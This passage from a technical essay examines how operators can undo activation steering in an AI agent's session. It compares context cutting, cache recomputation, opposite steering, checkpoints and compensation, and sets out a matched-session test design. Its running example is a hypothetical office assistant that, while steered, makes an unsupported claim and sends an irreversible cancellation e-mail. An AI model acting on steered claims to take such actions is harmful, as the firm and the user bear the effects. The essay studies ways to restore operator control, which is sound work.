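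The same could happen with the supplier spreadsheet, where the office assistant entered the contract's final date. Restoring last week's copy would remove the date and anything colleagues have added since. Clearing that one cell is safer if nobody has changed it since the assistant did.

### Cutting the context

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into the outside world and the agent's knowledge (its context, beliefs and accumulated information). They argue that cutting the context back to an earlier point can always restore this knowledge, and that the knowledge "is never the bottleneck". If this were true of steering, an operator could remove a claim the model made while steered by deleting the context from that claim onwards.

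The method is for users who change their minds during a task. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, cuts the context to just before that action, and compensates where it can. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, its results were about as good as those from restarting the task, and it discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

With steering, the context has to be cut before the first steered token, even if no harmful action took place until later. In the office session, the first harmful action is the e-mail, so the rule would cut the context just before it. But the steered reply about the notice period came one turn earlier and would stay in the context, so the assistant could read the 30-day claim again and write the same e-mail.

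Even a cut at the right place restores the agent's knowledge only under certain conditions. First, the server also has to clear any cache or recurrent state that steering affected, including system prompt blocks cached during someone else's steered request.

The assistant must also have no saved memory, because shortening the conversation does not change its notes file. *Revisable by Design* would presumably classify the line in that file as a reversible change to the outside world. That is fair, but the operator then has to reverse it separately.

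The remaining condition is that no new information arrives from the world that the agent changed. Let Eₖ be what the agent knew at step k, and W′ the state of the world now, after everything the agent has done since. When the agent resumes and uses a tool,

next knowledge = Eₖ + what the tool reads from W′

Restoring Eₖ exactly doesn't restore the old W, so the two histories can separate again at the next tool result. For the office assistant, the outcome depends on how much the operator removes:

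| What the operator does | Where the steered claim or its effects remain |
|---|---|
| Cuts the context just before the e-mail | In the reply, possibly its cached activations, the notes file and the inbox |
| Cuts before the steered reply and clears the affected cache | In the notes file and the inbox |
| Also removes the line from the notes file | In the inbox, the spreadsheet and the firm's own plans |

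After the most thorough of these clean-ups, the assistant has no record that it cancelled the contract. The firm's reply in the inbox would show the cancellation, but if the assistant doesn't open it and the manager asks again, the assistant may send a second notice with a different date. Removing the whole record would therefore make the assistant less safe here. It needs an accurate record that the e-mail was sent, without the unsupported claim that led to it.

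So the claim in *Revisable by Design* holds only if it means that an operator can shorten the text an agent reads, not that the agent will then go on as though the deleted steps had never happened. Zhai and colleagues partly allow for this by giving the planner the current state of the world as well as the shortened context.

Cutting the assistant's context doesn't change what the manager remembers, and the manager has read that the notice period is 30 days. The manager might then write, "Please confirm the 30 days with the cleaners," which would put the steered figure back in the conversation, this time in the user's words. Asking the manager to approve the e-mail before it went out might not have helped either, because the manager's information came from the same steered reply.

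## Restoring a steered session and testing the result

When an operator discovers that a steering vector was active during part of a session, the smallest repair is to set its strength, α, to zero. The most extensive is to start a new session and write to everyone the agent contacted. Repairs that remove more of the steering's influence usually also destroy more good work.

### Switching off and recomputing

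Setting α to zero ends the direct effect of steering but leaves the steered text, the cached activations, the notes and the effects of earlier actions in place.

The next option is to recompute everything from the first steered token onwards, which in the 920-token office conversation means at least the last 120 tokens. This takes only computing time, but the operator needs a way to stop the server from reusing the old blocks, such as a new cache salt.

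It is unclear how much recomputing the cache would change in practice. *VERS* added a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer. Steering removed at least 99% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph. At the tokens right after a break, which were about 1% of the total, steering changed probabilities by a median factor of 793. Recomputing the cache would presumably have made little difference in that experiment, because the edited entries had little effect on later tokens. A vector that acts on every token of a reply alters far more entries, so the result may not apply there.

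### Why steering the other way is not an undo

An operator might try to cancel earlier steering with αv by steering with −αv on the next turn. Subtracting αv immediately after adding it, at the same token and layer, restores the activation h exactly, because h + αv − αv = h. On the next turn, however, the operator subtracts αv from the activations of different tokens, after the earlier steering has already had its effects.

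Equal and opposite pushes also don't have equal and opposite effects, because the network is nonlinear. If f(h) is some score that the later layers compute, then for small α

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αa + α²b

f(h − αv) ≈ f(h) − αa + α²b

where a and b depend on h and v. If an operator applies one push and then the other, the terms in α cancel but the terms in α² add up.

For example, under the earlier formula for tool calls, a model with a margin of −3 calls the tool about 5% of the time. A shift of +2 raises this to 27%, while a shift of −2 lowers it only to 0.7%. Over two turns, one with each shift, the expected number of calls is 0.28, compared with 0.09 without steering.

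At low strengths, the squared term may be too small to matter. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found the nonlinear part negligible at the strengths it tested. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect, so vectors that had made jailbreaks more successful made them less so, and vice versa.

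Other behaviours respond unevenly. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) steered the length of answers in four models. Answers lengthened gradually, but they shortened by only 12% to 30% before the models abruptly began to produce nothing. A vector can also have the wrong sign from the start. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), difference-of-means vectors pushed the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers on three of four tasks. An operator who reversed such a vector might strengthen the behaviour that needed correcting.

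Using a separate vector for the opposite trait has its own side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. An operator who added an uncertainty vector to offset a confidence vector could get a more hesitant assistant that also checks fewer documents.

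The most favourable evidence for opposite steering comes from *Thinking Leakage* (2026), which used it to counteract a stage of training. The steered models became less accurate and more repetitive, mostly because they moved back towards the model from before that training. The earlier model also repeated itself on 84% of the questions where the steered models did. Opposite steering can therefore bring back some old behaviour, although here it counteracted a change to the weights, not to a conversation.

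Even an equal and opposite steering vector does not remove words the model has already generated. The office assistant would still have "30 days" in its history, and the opposite vector would only affect what it wrote next. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports a behaviour that persisted after researchers stopped driving the neuron behind it. They traced the persistence to the generated text by driving the neuron in the opposite direction and, in a separate control, by forcing the answer's opening words.

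The opposite vector also leaves its own trace in the cache. Suppose a later token gives a share w₁ of its attention to the steered reply and w₂ to the counter-steered one. If only the values matter, and steering shifts each of them by αBv or −αBv, the token's attention output shifts by

(w₁ − w₂)αBv

The shift is zero only when the two shares are equal, so the operator has replaced one trace with two that rarely cancel. For example, a token with hypothetical shares of 30% and 10% is shifted by 0.2αBv, while another with shares of 5% and 25% is shifted by −0.2αBv.

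### Telling the model to ignore what came before

A user or operator can also leave the conversation unchanged and tell the model to disregard part of it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested this with pressure from a user instead of steering. The user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and Shnaidman then tried nine repairs. The tests covered 14 combinations of seven open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two benchmarks. A repair counted as successful only if the model's average probabilities and accuracy came very close to those in a conversation without the pressure.

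| Repair | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The user withdraws the claim | 2 |
| A system message warns about the pressure | 2 |
| Ask the model to check its answer | 3 |
| Replace the history with a neutral summary | 11 |
| Rebuild the facts of the task | 12 |
| Remove the turns with the pressure | 14 |
| Start with a fresh context | 14 |

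In the five combinations with the largest effects, the wrong answer's probability returned to normal only when all the pressure was removed. After a request to ignore the pressure, it was 46 percentage points above normal. Deleting the strongest message lowered this to 41 points, and deleting the two strongest kinds lowered it to 28.

The ninth repair kept the whole history but added trusted evidence taken from the benchmark's answer key. Across all 14 combinations, it raised accuracy to 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after a simple request to ignore the pressure. This result is good for a user but doesn't restore the earlier behaviour, because the probability of the wrong answer fell below its normal level and the model did better than if the pressure had never happened.

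Shnaidman's histories contained both the user's claims and the model's replies, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed. A single steered sentence may also be easier to ignore than repeated insistence. But for the office assistant, the results suggest that showing it a signed contract would work better than telling it to forget what it said.

### Removing or replacing replies

Deleting steered replies goes further and often does less harm than one might expect. Huang and colleagues had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, write the next reply in real conversations using either the full history or a reduced one. GPT-5 then compared the replies.

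- With each earlier reply cut to a one-sentence summary, the new replies were often better than with the full history.
- With only the latest exchange, they were often about as good.
- With the user's messages but none of the assistant's replies, quality fell modestly, and the replies stayed on topic about as well.
- With only the current message, quality fell substantially.

Leaving out the assistant's earlier messages fails when the user refers back to something only the assistant wrote. In one conversation, the user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the list, a model can't identify that reference. In another conversation, though, the user's feedback on a storage plan was so specific that a model could start again from the user's messages alone.

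The researchers also looked for what they call context pollution, in which an earlier reply introduces an error or habit that spreads to later ones. A judge model flagged it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14%). For 96 of these, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the reply again. The judge flagged none of the new replies. Some would probably have passed on a second attempt even with the original history, because the experiment used only replies that the judge had already flagged. Still, this is good evidence that the content of the earlier replies was responsible, not the length of the history.

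Summaries did best in this comparison, but they are a risky way to repair a steered session, because a faithful summary would repeat the assistant's claim that the notice period is 30 days. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested a summariser instructed to preserve content and not look for errors. In 340 summaries, it never flagged a mistake by the assistant. Shnaidman's neutral summaries worked better, but they were designed to leave out the user's false claims.

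The November paper proposes a more selective approach. A second model, the analyser, reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants. It then compares this with the assistant's work and can do one of three things. "Augment" adds the analysis to the conversation. "Reset" replaces the conversation with the user's requirements and a statement of the work the analyser judged correct. "Rewrite" has a model restructure the whole history.

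When users revealed 107 database problems piece by piece, the assistant solved 56.1% with the full history, 69.2% with its own replies omitted and 75.7% with Reset. But in customer-service tasks that needed tools, all three models scored 0% when the assistant's turns were omitted, because this also deleted the tool results. The agents repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps. They scored 68% to 79% with the full history and 58% to 72% with a limited version of Reset.

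The analyser did much worse when it could see the assistant's replies while working out what the user wanted. Accuracy with Augment fell from 80% to 40% on maths and from 53% to 11% on code, although these figures come from single runs. In further tests, telling the analyser to rely only on the user's requirements did not solve the problem. An operator who uses an unsteered model to clean up a steered conversation should therefore leave the steered replies out of the model's input when it is working out what the user wanted.

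Reset also removed far more than the errors. It deleted a planted false statement in 123 of 126 conversations, but in a separate test it kept only 5 of 66 passages the assistant had written naturally. Reset seems to help mainly by rebuilding the task from the user's messages, so it works only if those messages contain everything the task needs.

The notice period is in the two contracts, which the assistant found before steering began, and not in the office manager's messages. The operator should therefore delete the steered reply but keep the earlier file search. This is easy if someone recorded α for each turn.

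The operator also has to recompute the cache from the first token of the manager's question, because the vector was already on while the model processed that question.

### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a session at one moment. The operator can return to the last checkpoint before steering and let the unsteered model write the reply again. This removes the steered reply and everything that followed from it, along with the notes if the checkpoint includes the notes file. It also discards any good work done since. The manager's later messages may not fit the new reply, because the manager asked to cancel the contract after the assistant had given the notice period.

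Restoring an agent's checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent did in other companies' systems. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 and is then restored to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The money has gone, but the agent has no record of sending it and may send it again. Repeated tool calls after a restore are a known problem in several agent frameworks, and Google's documentation for its framework warns that rewinding can't undo effects on outside systems.

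*ACRFence* keeps a log of irreversible effects outside the checkpoint. After a restore, the system either replays the recorded result or starts an explicitly separate branch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which compares this method with others, notes that it works only if someone has identified the effects as irreversible. None of the methods removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached an outside service.

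Keeping a lesson from the discarded work can also be useful. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built an agent that restores its environment and conversation but keeps a separate memory across the rollback. The memory contains the goal, facts about how the environment works, a history of earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, because the rollback may have made that information false.

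They tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, using DeepSeek-V3. The agent completed 67.9% of tasks without any recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with the lessons alone and 76.8% with both. These environments can be restored, unlike the cleaning firm's inbox.

A session that keeps a lesson from its steered period is meant to differ from the never-steered baseline. For the office assistant, a useful lesson might be "The folder has two unsigned contracts, with notice periods of 30 and 90 days. We have already e-mailed the firm giving 30 days' notice." A harmful one would be "The notice period is 30 days." Both could come from the same discarded work. Yu and colleagues recommend treating observations that depended on undone actions as history that needs rechecking. With steering, it also makes sense to switch the vector off before writing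 the lesson, and to base the lesson on documents and tool results rather than on the steered reply.

### Starting again and compensating

A new session drops the whole conversation and its cache. It can still load the notes file, and its system prompt may match blocks that the server cached under steering. The user loses every requirement, correction and draft from the old session and must re-enter any that still matter.

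None of these resets changes what the agent has done outside the session. Compensation is meant to offset those actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on sagas, an older database technique that splits a long process into small steps and pairs each with an operation that offsets it. For example, an agent that books a room would be ready to cancel the booking if a later step failed.

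Compensation can fail too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. An error message also doesn't prove that the original action failed. If the e-mail tool reported an error after the server had accepted the message, the cleaning firm may still have received it, so the operator should check before sending a correction or trying again.

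Permission is another practical obstacle. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a rule allowing an action should also allow the operation that compensates for it. Otherwise, an assistant allowed to cancel a contract might need someone else's approval to withdraw the cancellation, while the firm is already reassigning its staff.

The operator should copy the record of the agent's outside actions before using any reset that deletes history, because compensating for those actions requires knowing what they were.

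| Reset | What it clears | What it leaves | Useful work it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set α to zero | The direct effect on new tokens | Text, cache, notes and outside effects | None |
| Recompute the cache from the first steered token | Cache residue in this conversation | Text, notes and outside effects | None, apart from computing time |
| Remove or replace steered replies, and recompute | Those replies and their cached activations | Later replies that relied on them, notes and outside effects | Correct content in the replies, and anything the user refers back to |
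| Return to a checkpoint and regenerate | All text and cache from after the checkpoint, and notes if it includes them | Outside effects and what the user remembers | All later work, good or bad |
| Start a new session | The conversation and its cache | Saved notes, possibly shared cache blocks, and outside effects | The whole conversation |
| Compensate for outside actions | Some of the practical harm | The fact that the action happened, and everything inside the session | Sometimes other people's later work |

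### A test with matched sessions

The only way to find out whether a reset has worked is to compare the session with others that differ only in steering. Chebrolu and colleagues came closest with their four schedules of steered and unsteered turns, but they didn't test any resets. A fuller test could go as follows:

1. Prepare a set of tasks and run each one unsteered up to the point where steering would begin. Save the complete state, including copies of the files and a simulated inbox.
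2. Continue from each saved state in several ways: never steered, steered for one turn and then switched off, and steered for one turn and then reset by each method in the table.
3. Keep α at zero from then on, and send the same user messages in every condition.
4. Measure the results 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 turns after the switch-off.
5. Repeat every condition many times, generating the steered turn anew each time.

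Some never-steered sessions should also go through each reset, because a reset can change behaviour by itself. For any outcome Y,

remaining influence = Y(steered, reset) − Y(never steered, reset)

cost of the reset = Y(never steered, reset) − Y(never steered, no reset)

In a hypothetical example, never-steered sessions complete 80% of their tasks, or 72% if the experimenter deletes one reply, and steered sessions complete 70% after the same deletion. The deletion then accounts for 8 percentage points of the drop, and the remaining influence of steering accounts for 2. An experimenter who didn't test the deletion in never-steered sessions might attribute all 10 points to steering.

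Another useful condition is steering with a random vector of the same length, which shows whether an effect depends on the vector's direction or would follow from any disturbance. A second version of the test could use a simulated user who reacts to the assistant, since fixed messages exclude any effect the assistant's replies would have on what the user says next.

### What to measure

The first measure is the probability of each possible output. At each chosen turn, the experimenter copies the session, including its cache, and asks the copy a fixed question, such as how much notice the company has to give. Discarding the copy afterwards keeps the question out of the real session. If p and q are the average probabilities of each answer in two conditions, one measure of the difference is

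D = ½ Σ |p(answer) − q(answer)|

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose never-steered sessions give "30 days" a probability of 0.30, "90 days" 0.20 and "the contracts disagree" 0.50. After a switch-off, the figures are 0.75, 0.05 and 0.20. D is then ½(0.45 + 0.15 + 0.30) = 0.45.

Reading the model's probabilities directly can reveal a trace of steering that does not show up in sampled answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues estimate that this takes several orders of magnitude less compute than detecting such small shifts by sampling.

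The experimenter needs to check complete replies as well as the next token, because some behaviours take longer to appear. *Leverage Is Not Reach* drove a neuron that made a model multiply instead of add. When answers were limited to six tokens, the model didn't switch to multiplication at any driving strength, but it did when the limit was eight.

Where possible, task results should come from a fixed check, such as whether the e-mail gives the right notice period, because another model's judgements are less dependable. In the November study, one judge model preferred the rebuilt context to simple omission on real conversations, but in one check, three other judges preferred omission on the same replies.

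The experimenter should record which tools the agent called, with what details and in what order. It is just as important to record calls the agent didn't make, such as one to reopen a contract or ask a question.

### Separating steering from chance

Agents vary so much from run to run that one session per condition is nearly useless. In the November study, one method scored 84.2% on the customer-service tasks in a single run but averaged 47.4% over three later runs. The researchers looked for a cause but did not find one.

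They handled this better in another experiment. For 111 passages in earlier assistant turns, they generated the final reply repeatedly with and without the passage, keeping everything else the same. Removing the passage changed accuracy by at least 25 percentage points in 16 cases, but they calculated that chance alone would produce about nine such cases. A steering test needs the same kind of baseline. An experimenter can get one by randomly splitting the never-steered sessions into two groups and comparing them. D will be above zero even between these groups, so only a clearly larger value is evidence that steering had an effect.

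As a rough guide, detecting a difference d between two percentages near p takes

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

sessions per condition, for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. Near 50%, a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 400 sessions and one of 5 points takes about 1,600. Matching sessions by task can reduce these numbers. Counting 20 turns of one session as 20 independent results would be a mistake, because they share the same history.

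Failing to find a difference doesn't show that a reset worked, because an experiment as small as that of Chebrolu and colleagues can miss a fairly large difference. The experimenter should decide in advance what range of differences is acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that range. Shnaidman's limits included 2.5 percentage points for the probability of the wrong answer and 1 point for accuracy.

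### Counting irreversible actions

The experimenter should keep a separate running total of irreversible actions, starting when steering begins, because their effects remain after the average behaviour has returned to normal. The total should distinguish actions taken during steering from those taken after the switch-off, and include any that an agent repeats after a restore.

The test tasks must give the agent a chance to do lasting damage. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* could not use one benchmark to study side effects because the benchmark's tasks only involved reading information.

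Rare actions also take many sessions to rule out. If an action never occurs in n sessions, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. A model that sends no unwanted e-mails in 300 sessions could therefore still send them in 1% of sessions, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions.

### Why a single-turn check passes

The simplest test is to switch steering off, ask the model some separate questions and compare its answers with those of a model that was never steered. In the earlier notation, both sides of this comparison are

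π(· | question, empty cache, no notes, untouched world; α = 0)

The two distributions are identical by construction, whatever happened in the steered conversation. The test would give the same result whether the assistant had cancelled one contract or fifty, so it checks only mechanism-level reversibility.

Asking one question in the old session is better, since it includes the history, but the result depends on the question. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a vague question and filler text, their model could tell steered from unsteered conversations 84% of the time, but with a more precise question and no filler it did no better than chance.
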